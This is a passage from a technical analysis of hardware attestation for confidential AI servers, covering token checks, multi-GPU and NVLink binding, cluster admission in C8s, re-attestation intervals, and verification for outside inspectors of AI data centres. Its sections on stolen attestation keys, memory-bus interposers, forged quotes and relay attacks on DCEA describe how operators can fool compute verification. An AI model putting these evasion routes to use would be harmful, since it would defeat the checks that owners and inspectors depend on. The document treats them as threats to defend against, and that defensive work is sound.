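Intel states that Trust Authority is not a key-management service, so the model's owner needs a separate service to hold the key and control its release. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives an example of such a deployment, with an encrypted model and a VM that nobody can log in to.

The following procedure applies to both Intel's composite token and the proposed EAR profile.

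1. **Challenge.** Send a fresh nonce and keep a record of it.
2. **Signature and expiry.** Verify the token with a key from the verifier's known address, not from an address in the token. Intel's sample token is valid for five minutes and the one from Kostal and colleagues for eight hours, so set a shorter limit if necessary.
3. **Freshness.** Find the nonce in the components' evidence, or recompute any value derived from it. In an EAR token, the nonce at the top level shows only that the result is new, and the evidence could be older.
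4. **Policy.** Require the identifier and hash of your own policy among the matched policies, if the verifier reports them, and reject any unmatched policy.
5. **CPU and VM.** Require approved measurements, debug mode switched off, and a security status of `UpToDate`. Allow exceptions only for specific advisories that you have assessed.
6. **GPUs.** Require the expected number of GPUs, a different identity for each, and a pass for each. Check the purpose field if there is one.
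7. **Binding.** Apply the table below.
8. **Transfer key.** Confirm that the VM's signed evidence covers the public key, then encrypt the model key with it.

The last step is useful even if the verifier has already extracted the transfer key, because the extracted key can differ from the key of the same name in the VM's own claims. The two values differ in the sample from Kostal and colleagues, but both are obviously shortened, so this is probably a slip. In a real token, such a difference should stop the release.

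| Binding claim | What the relying party should do |
|---|---|
| "true", from a verifier whose checks meet the standard above | Continue |
| "true", from a verifier whose checks are not known | Treat it as "unknown" |
| "unknown" | Withhold the key unless you can check the binding yourself |
| Missing, as in Intel's composite token | Treat it as "unknown" |
| "false" | Refuse, and find out which comparison failed |
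| Any other value | Refuse, because the token is malformed |

To check the binding itself, the relying party needs the raw evidence or GPU identifiers covered by the VM's signature. The EAR format has an optional field for raw evidence, so the relying party can require the verifier to include it.

Withholding the key when the value is "unknown" will sometimes stop an honest operator's server from working. An owner who wants protection from the operator should still withhold it, but one who trusts the operator and its host software might accept "unknown", since a loose bundle can be enough in that case.

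### When two verifiers contribute

Deshpande and colleagues describe a lead verifier that receives all the evidence and splits it among component verifiers. Each component verifier returns a signed partial result, and the lead verifier combines them. Intel and NVIDIA divide the work in much the same way, with Intel as the lead verifier.

Splitting the evidence makes the lead verifier responsible for binding. NVIDIA receives only the GPU evidence, so it can't compare that evidence with the quote. Intel receives both and could compare them before it replaces the GPU evidence with NVIDIA's conclusions.

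The lead verifier is also a single point of failure. Deshpande and colleagues warn that a compromised one could approve bad evidence or combine the partial results wrongly. Intel's sample token contains NVIDIA's claims without NVIDIA's signature, so the relying party couldn't detect whether Intel had changed them. A relying party that doesn't want to depend on Intel to report the claims accurately should get NVIDIA's original signed tokens and compare them with the `nvgpu` section.

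If the relying party instead consults Intel and NVIDIA separately, neither can verify the link between the VM and the GPU, so the relying party has to check it. It should require that both verifiers report a pass, that the GPU nonce is derived from the relying party's challenge and the VM's key, and that the GPU identities in NVIDIA's result match those in the VM's signed data. If two verifiers disagree about the same component, the relying party should act on the worse result. If a verifier reports "true" for binding, that value covers only the components in its own result.

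## Attesting multi-GPU servers and clusters, and re-attesting after changes

A binding value of "true" covers the connection between the VM and each GPU, but not the connections between the GPUs, which large models depend on. The largest model in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* has 397 billion parameters at one byte each, or 397 GB. A B200 GPU has 183 GB of usable memory, so the model must be split across at least three GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results computed from users' prompts. In NVIDIA's servers, this traffic travels over NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs, and through switch chips called NVSwitches.

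The VM's encrypted sessions identify the eight GPUs in the example server, but they don't show that GPU 1's NVLink connections lead only to the other seven, or what firmware the switches run. How much this matters depends on whether the GPUs encrypt what they send each other.

### Hopper: unencrypted links and attested switches

NVIDIA normally treats NVLink and the switches as untrusted, according to the *Introduction* to its multi-GPU verification tool. The sending GPU therefore has to encrypt data with its copy engine and the receiving GPU has to decrypt it, which slows some workloads. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA offers a Protected PCIe mode that skips this step. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs stays encrypted, but the GPUs send each other unencrypted data, so the switches have to be trustworthy.

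NVIDIA (2025) supports this mode only on air-cooled servers in which one VM receives all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches, so no other customer's VM can share the switches. The example server would then have sixteen parts to attest instead of twelve.

A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that someone with physical access could still read the data on the links. It adds that an attacker would need a protocol analyser for a proprietary link, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles might stop a dishonest technician, but they are less reassuring against an operator who has the hardware for years and wants a valuable model.

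NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes how the verification tool checks the group:

1. It counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is in the right mode.
2. It collects the GPUs' evidence and has it checked, either locally or by NVIDIA's remote service.
3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
4. It checks that the devices are connected in the expected configuration.
5. It sets the GPUs to the ready state.

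The fourth step is the one that checks whether the eight GPUs form a group, but NVIDIA's description doesn't say what the tool compares. The check would be strong if each GPU's signed report named the switches on its links and each switch's report named its GPUs. If the tool relied on the driver's description of the connections, the check would be only as trustworthy as the driver.

A remote verifier should also find out how the VM ran the tool. The tool can load evidence from a file instead of collecting it from the devices, and a file from the host could contain another server's evidence. In the sample run of NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, so neither comes from a remote verifier. A designer could adapt the constructed REPORTDATA calculation by sending *n*_GPU to all twelve devices and including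 all twelve reports in *E*. The tool's policy files are built in, so an owner with stricter requirements needs a separate check.

### Blackwell: encrypted links

The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode in which one VM can receive up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the links have their own encryption hardware, which runs at nearly full speed. NVIDIA's August 2025 software release still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, but a user later reported in the same thread that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590.

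In the *Benchmarking* tests, confidential mode slowed inference on a well-configured model by about 1.5 per cent on four B200s and about 3 per cent on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, entirely because traffic between GPUs was encrypted. For inference, at least, performance is little reason to accept unencrypted links on this hardware.

| | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode |
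|---|---|---|
| CPU–GPU traffic | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU–GPU traffic | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one VM | Eight | Up to eight |
| Evidence from switches | Four reports | Not described in NVIDIA's white paper |
| Who checks the group | NVIDIA's tool | Not described in NVIDIA's white paper |

A switch, like a network card, could stay untrusted if it carries only encrypted data. But this works only if each GPU shares its link keys with the right GPUs and nobody else. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't explain how the GPUs agree on these keys or authenticate one another. A designer should ask NVIDIA whether a GPU in this mode will refuse to exchange data with a GPU outside its VM, and which signed measurement shows this.

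It also matters who controls the routing software. On recent systems, Fabric Manager handles routing on the GPUs' side and divides the GPUs into partitions, while a second program sets the switches' routing tables (NVIDIA describes both in its Fabric Manager guide). Whether Fabric Manager runs in the host or the VM depends on the GPU generation, according to a reply in *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*. If traffic is properly encrypted, a host that controls the routing can block or misdirect it but can't read it. If the links are unencrypted, the host could send the data to a GPU of its choice, which is presumably why Hopper's mode gives the switches to the VM.

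### What the Azure profile leaves out

The Azure profile by Kostal and colleagues avoids these questions by assuming that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink. Each GPU then exchanges data only with the VM, so separate bindings between the VM and each GPU are enough.

The assumption excludes any model that several GPUs run together over NVLink, such as the 397 GB model, and most multi-GPU training. It also excludes the normal use of Hopper's Protected PCIe mode. It still allows a VM to run eight copies of a smaller model, one on each GPU. GPUs could in principle exchange data through the VM instead of over NVLink, but in the *Benchmarking* tests the encrypted path between the CPU and a GPU carried only about 10 GB per second, because each GPU's session used a single CPU core.

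If a relying party receives "true" under this profile for a VM that splits a model across GPUs, it should treat the links between the GPUs as "unknown".

### NVLink across a rack

NVLink can also connect GPUs in different servers. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which all 72 GPUs can communicate unless an administrator divides them into partitions. A platform token for one server in such a rack describes only part of the machine that runs the model.

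NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 as extending confidential computing to a whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A composition endorsement for this rack would have to list all those chips. The verifier would also need trustworthy evidence of how the rack is partitioned, since two GPUs on the list can belong to different customers.

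Switch evidence only partly shows that traffic goes to the right partition. NVIDIA's guide to attesting its switch systems describes a separate root of trust that signs a measurement of the NVSwitch firmware through SPDM 1.1. That firmware could be correct even if the routing tables sent traffic to the wrong partition.

### Admitting servers to a cluster

Traffic between servers that don't share NVLink crosses an ordinary network. *C8s* extends attestation across a cluster of such servers managed by Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and its control software assigns each pod to a server, or node. A cloud provider often operates that software, so C8s treats it as untrusted. Admission depends instead on a verifier called the Certificate Distribution Service (CDS), which runs in its own confidential VM.

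When each node is a confidential VM, admission works like this:

1. The operator checks the attestation evidence of the first CDS by hand and signs a list of allowed measurements.
2. A new node starts and asks the CDS to admit it. The CDS sends a nonce.
3. The node returns its CPU report, along with evidence from any GPUs. The CDS checks the certificates, signatures, nonce, measurements and security version, then issues the node a credential.
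4. When a pod is about to start on the node, software there compares the container's hash with a signed list. The pod generates a key pair, and the node's attestation service signs a statement containing the node's report, the container's hash and the pod's public key.
5. The CDS checks this statement and issues the pod a certificate for that key.

By default, C8s instead gives each pod its own confidential VM, which sends its report directly to the CDS. This isolates pods from each other in hardware, but two pods can't share a GPU.

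C8s says the CDS checks the GPU evidence alongside the CPU measurement, but doesn't explain how the CDS verifies that the GPU is attached to that VM. The measured guest software would still have to compare the GPU's identity in the report with its identity in the session.

### Attested TLS between nodes

An ordinary TLS certificate ties a public key to a name, and a C8s certificate also ties it to attestation evidence. The confidential VM generates the key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its signed report. The CDS recomputes the hash and refuses to issue a certificate if it doesn't match the one in the report. When two pods connect, each proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. An attacker who copies a pod's report can't use it for another connection, because the private key never leaves the VM.

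The pods check only the CDS's signature on each other's certificates, so one appraisal serves any number of connections. C8s states that these connections end at the pod, but it also states that with node-level VMs they currently end at a proxy on the node, which holds the certificates of every pod there. With such a proxy, the connection is good evidence of which node is at the other end, but the identity of the pod depends on the proxy choosing the right certificate.

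Clients outside the cluster connect to an attested entry point, which has to show that its evidence is recent. The CDS signs the current time, and the entry point puts that signature in a new attestation report. The client accepts the report for a set period, typically minutes. C8s puts the signature in the report's REPORT_DATA field and the public key in a separate field. TDX and SEV-SNP have only one such field, so an implementation would probably have to hash the signature and key together.

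### What remains trusted in C8s

C8s relies on the chip makers, the CDS and the code in the confidential VMs. Someone who stole the CDS's signing key could issue certificates to unattested machines and impersonate pods, though they couldn't decrypt earlier traffic. C8s also relies on whoever houses the servers not to attack them physically. In a public cloud, this is usually the same company whose host software the customer distrusts.

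It is less clear how far customers must trust the operator. C8s lists operators with privileged access as untrusted, yet the operator signs the list of allowed measurements and could add a program that leaks data. The CDS shows anyone the current list and the previous one, so a customer can look for such a program. But the operator could hide the entry by removing it and then updating the list once more. A complete public history of the list, which C8s proposes as future work, would prevent this.

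### Network cards and encrypted traffic

C8s treats the network as untrusted and doesn't rely on evidence from network cards. That is reasonable for confidentiality, because an attacker who controlled a card could learn no more from encrypted traffic than one who controlled the switch at the other end of its cable.

A network card's evidence is more useful to an inspector. It helps establish how many network cards a server has and which models they are, and therefore roughly how fast the server can exchange data with other servers. That speed affects whether the server could take part in a large training run.

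In confidential mode, NVIDIA doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Data for a GPU in another server therefore has to pass through the VM, which can encrypt it before it reaches the card. The *Benchmarking* tests didn't measure traffic between servers, but each GPU's path to the CPU is limited to about 10 GB per second, which suggests that training across servers could slow down considerably.

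### Events that should void a result

A result describes the server when its parts produced their evidence. Some later events should void it immediately.

| Event | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| GPU reset or driver restart | The VM is using the same GPU | GPU authentication and attestation, plus the switch and topology checks on Hopper |
| Hot-plug (adding or removing a device while the server runs) | The list of parts is correct | The platform token, checked against an updated composition endorsement |
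| Firmware update | The measurements match, and an NVIDIA GPU has the same attestation key | The device's evidence, checked against new approved values |
| VM migration | The VM runs on the attested processor with the attested GPUs | Everything, before the VM receives another secret |
| Move to another NVLink partition | The GPU can exchange data only with the expected group | GPU evidence and the partition check |
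| New revocation or security advisory | The approved values are still acceptable | The whole appraisal, with current data |

A GPU reset largely enforces re-attestation by itself, because the session keys don't survive it. The driver also destroys these keys when nothing is using the GPU, so an idle period would force the server to attest again. To prevent this, NVIDIA recommends persistence mode, which keeps the driver active. By default, NVIDIA's drivers also require a reset when a GPU moves between NVLink partitions. An alternative "trusted" mode apparently doesn't, so a scheme that uses it has to detect such moves some other way.

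Migration is more dangerous because the VM's private keys are in its memory and would move with it, so a certificate issued for the old server would still work on the new one. The safest rule is to prohibit migration and have the verifier check that setting wherever the CPU's evidence includes it. If the operator needs migration, the VM should discard its keys and attest from the beginning on the new server.

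The host usually detects these events first, and a dishonest host can hide them. Software in the VM will detect a lost GPU session, but probably not a firmware update on a network card that another VM controls. The verifier's results therefore also need a time limit.

### Choosing a re-attestation interval

Re-attestation can detect a replaced device, a revoked certificate, a version that is no longer accepted, or firmware that has changed, if it has been measured since the change. It usually can't detect an intruder who exploits a bug in the running VM, because a new quote repeats the measurements taken at boot.

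Suppose the verifier checks the server every *T* hours and each result is valid for *L* hours, where *L* is at least *T*. A detectable change happens at a random time, the next check fails, and the relying party keeps using the last good result until it expires. Then

average exposure = *L* − *T*/2, and longest exposure = *L*.

If the verifier checks a server every eight hours and each result is valid for eight hours, the last good result remains valid for an average of four hours after the server changes. If the verifier checks hourly but keeps the eight-hour lifetime, the average rises to seven and a half hours, because the last good result is newer when the change happens. More frequent checks help only if results also expire sooner or the relying party learns of the failed check.

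The table sets *L* equal to *T*. Each check covers twelve pieces of evidence for the example server, or sixteen with Hopper's four switches.

| Interval and lifetime | Pieces of evidence per day | With four switches | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,456 | 4,608 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 288 | 384 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 36 | 48 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
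| 24 hours | 12 | 16 | 12 hours | 24 hours |

A designer who can put rough prices on checks and exposure can calculate the best interval. Let *c* be the cost of one round of checks, λ the number of harmful changes per hour and *h* the harm per hour of exposure. The total hourly cost is *c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2, which is lowest at

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*)).

For example, if a round costs one cent, two harmful changes happen a year and each hour of exposure costs $1,000, the best interval is about 18 minutes. These prices are invented, but bad guesses change the result only moderately because the formula takes a square root. If the harm is a hundred times greater, the best interval is ten times shorter.

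This calculation works for prompts, since an hour of exposure reveals roughly an hour's prompts, but not for weights. At 10 GB per second, an attacker could copy the 397 GB model in about 40 seconds, so no practical interval would protect weights already on a compromised server. The owner has to rely on the checks made before the weights are released and on session keys that stop working when a GPU changes.

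The formula also assumes that changes happen at random times. An operator who knows that checks come exactly on the hour can make a change just after one check and undo it before the next. Extra challenges at unpredictable times make this riskier for the operator. If they average one an hour, a change that lasts ten minutes has about a 15 per cent chance of coinciding with one.

Very short certificate lifetimes make the system fragile. In C8s, existing certificates keep working if the CDS fails, but only until they expire, so with five-minute certificates a ten-minute outage would disconnect the whole cluster. C8s uses lifetimes of hours inside the cluster. For the example server, a one-hour lifetime with renewal every half hour would be a sensible starting point, because one renewal could fail without disconnecting the server. The server would produce 576 pieces of evidence a day, and the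 average exposure would be 45 minutes.

TLS normally checks a certificate only when a connection opens, so a connection that stays open for a week could continue long after a one-hour certificate expires. The software at each end should close the connection, or require new evidence, when the certificate used to open it expires.

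## Attacks that remain when components are bound

Re-attestation can detect a changed component only while that component's signing key is secret. Someone who has stolen the key can alter the component and sign a false report at every check showing that it is unchanged. Binding has the same weakness, because each link between two components depends on a signature from at least one of them.

### What fails when a key is stolen

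| Stolen key | What the attacker can forge | What the verifier can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| CPU's attestation key | The VM's measurements, its public key and its list of GPUs | The GPUs that answered are genuine and run known firmware |
| One GPU's keys | That GPU's reports and its side of the encrypted session | The VM runs the expected software, and the other seven GPUs are genuine |
| Platform root of trust's key | Platform firmware measurements, labels and hashes | Each device's own signed evidence is sound, and so is the VM's quote |
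| Verifier's signing key | Any result, for any machine | Nothing from the results alone, though the raw evidence is still sound |

A stolen CPU key damages binding the most, because the verifier can no longer trust any conclusion about the VM, including which GPUs it uses. The GPUs' own signatures remain valid, which helps an inspector who is counting chips but not the owner of the model weights, whose decryption key the attacker now has.

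If a verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker doesn't need to steal a key from the customer's server. The attacker can buy one server, take as long as needed to extract its key, and use that key to impersonate any service that depends on the verifier.

An attacker who has GPU 3's keys can run a program on the host that completes the key exchange with the driver as if it were GPU 3. The attacker then receives whatever the VM sends to that GPU. This includes an eighth of the weights if the model is split evenly across the server's eight GPUs, or all of them if each GPU holds a full copy. If the guest software doesn't check that all eight identities differ, the attacker can use the same keys to impersonate every GPU.

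The table assumes that the platform root of trust is the lead attester. If the VM is the lead attester instead, its signature depends on the CPU's key, so compromising one compromises the other.

An attacker who has the verifier's signing key can sign a passing result for a machine that doesn't exist. A relying party could detect this if it also checked the raw evidence or required a result from a second, independent verifier.

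### Memory-bus attacks and the vendors' threat models

TEE.fail, the attack that produced forged TDX quotes, requires physical access to a server. The attacker puts an interposer between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing between them. According to Intel (2025), the attacker in the closely related WireTap attack builds a dictionary that translates encrypted values into plaintext, which is feasible when the data has few possible values.

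According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the equipment costs about $1,000 and the attack takes about 15 minutes. The essay also reports that the researchers forged a quote with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that the attacker must also control the operating system kernel. The server's operator normally has that control.

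Intel and AMD both place this kind of attack outside their threat models. Intel says the work by Chuang and colleagues doesn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this exclusion as the reason AMD plans no mitigations.

A few weeks later, AMD made an exception for another attack that requires physical access, covered in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, and issued updates as an extra layer of defence. This is probably because AMD can update firmware, whereas the Ritual essay argues that no update can repair the memory encryption built into the chip.

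The vendors have a reasonable case. A large cloud provider has guards, cameras and access controls, so an interposer would be difficult to install unnoticed. A provider caught attacking its own customers would also lose far more business than it could gain. *Move fast, make shit*, a confidential-computing engineer's blog, argues that customers have to trust their host anyway, because any system can be broken, especially by someone with physical access. On this view, confidential computing is mainly a way to stop a trusted host from complying with secret legal demands for customers' data.

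But the industry has promised more than that. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* gives the definition used by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Its examples of parties that should be unable to read protected data include the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

Several blockchain networks depend on this promise because strangers run their servers and attestation is the main reason to trust them. WireTap used a forged attestation to join one network's test system and received a secret meant only for genuine servers. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run a server or began to do so.

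With those restrictions, the networks largely concede the vendors' point, since they now have to vet the operators whom attestation was supposed to make harmless. The vendors are entitled to limit what they promise, but a relying party can trust a quote only if somebody guards the server, and the quote contains no evidence of this.

An attacker can also forge a CPU's evidence without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes an attack in which malicious motherboard firmware skips two calls that should lock the processor's memory routing. The host can then read a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD treats this one as a flaw, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists mitigations. A verifier can therefore require a corrected version, which it can't do for a memory-bus attack.

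### Inspecting AI data centres from outside

An inspector faces the situation that the vendors exclude. The operator under inspection owns the building, employs the guards and may keep the servers for years, so it can easily carry out an attack that takes 15 minutes and $1,000. Once it has a CPU key, it can present evidence of an approved inference program while the server trains a new model.

A government might also compel a domestic chip maker to hand over its signing keys. The Ritual essay raises this possibility for the United States and calls it speculative, but an inspector from a rival country could hardly dismiss it.

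Attestation would therefore have to supplement physical inspection. Inspectors could seal the servers, return unannounced to look for interposers, and treat the evidence from any server with a broken seal as void. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a similar approach for hardware outside the cloud, in which a trusted authority would use attestation, tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors to vouch for a machine.

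An operator needs the interposer only once, to extract a key. If the operator then removes the device, an inspector who seals the server later will find nothing wrong. The seal therefore has to go on before the operator receives the server, or the server needs a new key after it is sealed.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Users of a cloud service have an easier problem. Many would trust a large provider's data center, but they can't tell whether the service runs there. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek et al.) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to prove that it does. DCEA combines Intel's evidence about the VM with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. It aims to defeat the mix-and-match attack, in which an operator runs the VM on its own machine and forwards the TPM requests to an honest machine in the cloud.

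The more demanding version is for "bare-metal" servers, where a tenant rents the whole machine and installs its own, untrusted host software.

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software into two registers of the physical TPM. The measured software includes a virtual TPM for the VM to use.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers contain approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the new public key *AK*, and the provider's certificate identifies the physical TPM.
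3. The VM computes *h* = SHA-384(*AK* ‖ *n*), where *n* is the verifier's nonce, and puts *h* in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and the provider's certificate, recomputes *h*, and compares the VM's boot measurements in the quote with those from the virtual TPM.

The last comparison is possible because Intel's hardware and the virtual TPM each record the VM's boot. For example, the TPM's register 0 corresponds to MRTD, and registers 2 to 5 together correspond to RTMR1. A mismatch exposes a careless relay, but the verifier still needs the provider's certificate for the TPM to identify the machine, even when the records match.

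In the other version, the provider runs both the host software and the virtual TPM. This is simpler, but the link depends on the provider's honesty rather than on a hardware seal.

Rezabek and colleagues prove that the protocol is indistinguishable from an ideal confidential VM that can attest to its own location, even if an attacker controls the host. The proof assumes that the CPUs and TPMs are genuine, that the provider issues correct certificates and that nobody tampers with hardware in the provider's building. A cloud customer could reasonably accept these assumptions.

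A less obvious assumption concerns how the VM learns *AK*. In the formal model, the VM receives the key and the TPM's signature from the host, which it distrusts. Suppose the operator runs the VM in building A and also rents an honest cloud server in building B with identical software. The host forwards *n* to the server in building B, obtains a valid TPM signature, and gives the VM that signature and the remote server's key. The VM hashes that key, so *h* is correct, and the boot measurements also match.

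The proof treats this as impossible because the remote key is sealed. But the seal only stops altered software from using the key, and the cloud server in this example runs the approved software. DCEA therefore seems to need a path between the VM and its own TPM that the host can't redirect.

It would also work for the provider to supply a record of which processor and TPM share a server. The verifier could then compare that record with the processor's identifier in the VM's evidence. Rezabek and colleagues mention the identifier, but their list of the verifier's checks doesn't include this comparison.

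*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach) also relies on time limits to expose long relay paths. The timings from the original tests, averaged over 500 runs, suggest that these limits would catch only slow relays.

| Step | VM managed by the provider | Bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM evidence | 0.3 s | 0.55 s |
| TDX quote | 0.05 s | 1.1 s |
| Comparison of measurements | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
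| Total, one after another | 0.55 s | 1.85 s |

Relaying to a machine 1,000 kilometres away adds about 10 milliseconds. This is less than 2 per cent of the time the physical TPM takes, and the TPM's own timing fluctuates. The published total of roughly 0.6 seconds matches the managed VM but not the bare-metal server. The time on either machine would be acceptable for an hourly check. These tests measured speed and did not try the attack.

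DCEA also needs features that few providers offer. Of the five that Rezabek and colleagues surveyed, only Google Cloud supported both versions. DCEA doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no equivalent of the RTMRs. It also links the VM only to a TPM and doesn't cover the GPUs, so the example server would still need measured guest software to authenticate them.

### CCxTrust, an earlier link between CPU and TPM

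Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CCxTrust*, had already linked the two kinds of evidence by nesting one inside the other. Either the TPM signs a statement that contains the VM's report, or the VM's report contains the TPM's statement. This prevents an attacker from combining reports that the two components signed separately. In a prototype with AMD SEV-SNP, nesting was also 24 per cent more efficient than attesting each component separately.

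Nesting, like a hash in REPORTDATA, doesn't show where the inner report came from. CCxTrust also relies on the cluster owner's certificate authority to register each machine. That authority could record which CPU and TPM belong together, but a customer would have to trust the owner to keep the record honestly.

The version in which the TPM signs last requires a new TPM command, so ordinary TPMs can't run it. In their security analysis, Shang and colleagues argue that an attacker with direct access to the memory bus couldn't decrypt the data, but TEE.fail showed otherwise a year later.

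### Lists of approved CPUs

A simpler defence is to check whether a known provider has claimed the processor as its own. The Ritual essay explains why this is necessary on Google Cloud. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs use, so anyone can run that firmware on a TDX server at home and get a quote that looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), is a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). Flashbots, the company behind DCEA, explains how it works in *Mind the Gap*. Each processor has a permanent number, and each platform has an identity that changes after a factory reset. Intel signs a manifest that connects the two. The provider checks the processors against its inventory and endorses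 the platform identity. The verifier then looks for that identity in the quote.

An approved list makes a stolen CPU key much less useful. A key from a second-hand server no longer works, because no provider has endorsed that server. The attacker needs a key from a machine in the provider's fleet, and the provider's guards protect those machines. If the provider discovers a theft, it can reset the machine, and forged quotes with the old identity will then fail.

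The list is accurate only if the provider keeps its records current. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building, and the machine would keep its valid identity until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. Short-lived endorsements would shorten that period. POE also provides no evidence about the host software, which DCEA measures on bare-metal servers.

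Intel's tools are at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced a first release that extracts the identities from quotes and certificates. The Ritual essay reports no announced equivalent for AMD. It describes an alliance, also named Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a processor. The provider doesn't have to sign anything, but somebody has to check every processor.

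The inspected party would normally sign the POE list, which is a drawback for an inspector. Inspectors could instead seal a server, reset its identity and endorse the new identity themselves. They would need Intel to confirm that the reset also defeats an operator who extracted keys before the server was sealed.

### Network timing and GPU fingerprints

Network timing can test a claimed location without any signature from the operator. If a measuring device at a known place gets a reply after a round trip of ρ seconds, the server can be no further away than

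*r* = ½ρ*v*,

where *v* is the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres per second. A reply after 0.79 milliseconds puts the server within 79 kilometres. Many devices give many circles, and the server must be where all of them overlap.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested this on rented GPUs. For a machine with a B200, 169 devices around the world returned timings, one of which was discarded as physically impossible. The rest placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. An earlier test, which measured from a different server in Sofia to 30 landmarks, was much less precise and wrongly accepted Reykjavik as the server's location.

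An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the responder is nearby. A slow reply proves nothing, because the delay may be deliberate. Even when the reply is fast, the responder may be a relay that answers for a server elsewhere.

Alpay and Alpay try to rule out relays by fingerprinting the GPU. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory, a pattern that depends on the physical chip. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the median variation was 0.09 clock cycles. The program also distinguished two GPUs with complete accuracy, but they were different models, with 170 and 188 processing units. Detecting substitution in the example server requires distinguishing two GPUs of the same model, which is harder, and for this Alpay and Alpay cite earlier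 research.

Even a unique fingerprint wouldn't show where the GPU is. The network test times replies from an open port on the server, not the fingerprint scan. A full scan of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal to circle the Earth several times, so it is too slow to locate the GPU by timing. A small computer in the declared city could answer the network test while the fingerprinted GPU ran on another continent. The fingerprint also isn't secret, so an operator who had recorded it could probably make altered software return the same numbers. Running the fingerprinting program inside an attested VM would make this harder.

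| Method | Whom the verifier has to trust | Use to an outside inspector |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The provider and the chip makers | Only if somebody other than the operator certifies the TPMs |
| Approved-CPU list | Intel and whoever signs the list | Good, if inspectors sign it after sealing the servers |
| Human witnesses | The witnesses and the CPU maker | Good for a small number of servers |
| Network timing | Owners of the measuring devices | Can show that the machine which replied is in the declared region |
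| GPU fingerprint | The software that takes the measurements | Might reveal a replaced GPU, if it can separate GPUs of one model |

### The privacy cost of stable identities

Most of these defences need a fixed identifier, which also lets other people track the hardware. Every VM on an Intel TDX processor can read an identifier unique to that processor, so two customers who compared their evidence could discover they had shared a machine. A cloud TPM's certificate often includes the region and zone. On Google Cloud, according to Flashbots, it also includes the customer's project. Someone who collected evidence for months could estimate how many servers a company runs and notice when it moves them.

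POE's resettable identity limits this kind of tracking. A GPU's owner can't reset its permanent identity key or its timing pattern.

Rezabek and colleagues suggest having the VM compare the TPM's evidence with the quote and release only a yes or no. This keeps the certificate private, but the verifier must then rely on the VM's answer alone, which an attacker with a stolen CPU key could forge. They also outline a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would show the TPM's certificate comes from an approved provider without revealing which one. They expect the main difficulty to be persuading providers to publish the necessary lists.

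To detect that the same GPU appears in two servers, an inspector must be able to recognise it, so the attestation results can't be fully anonymous. A verifier could give each relying party a code computed from the GPU's identity and a secret key reserved for that party. The inspector would see the same code wherever the GPU appeared, but other relying parties would get different codes for it, so they couldn't match their records. The verifier would still know the GPU's real identity.
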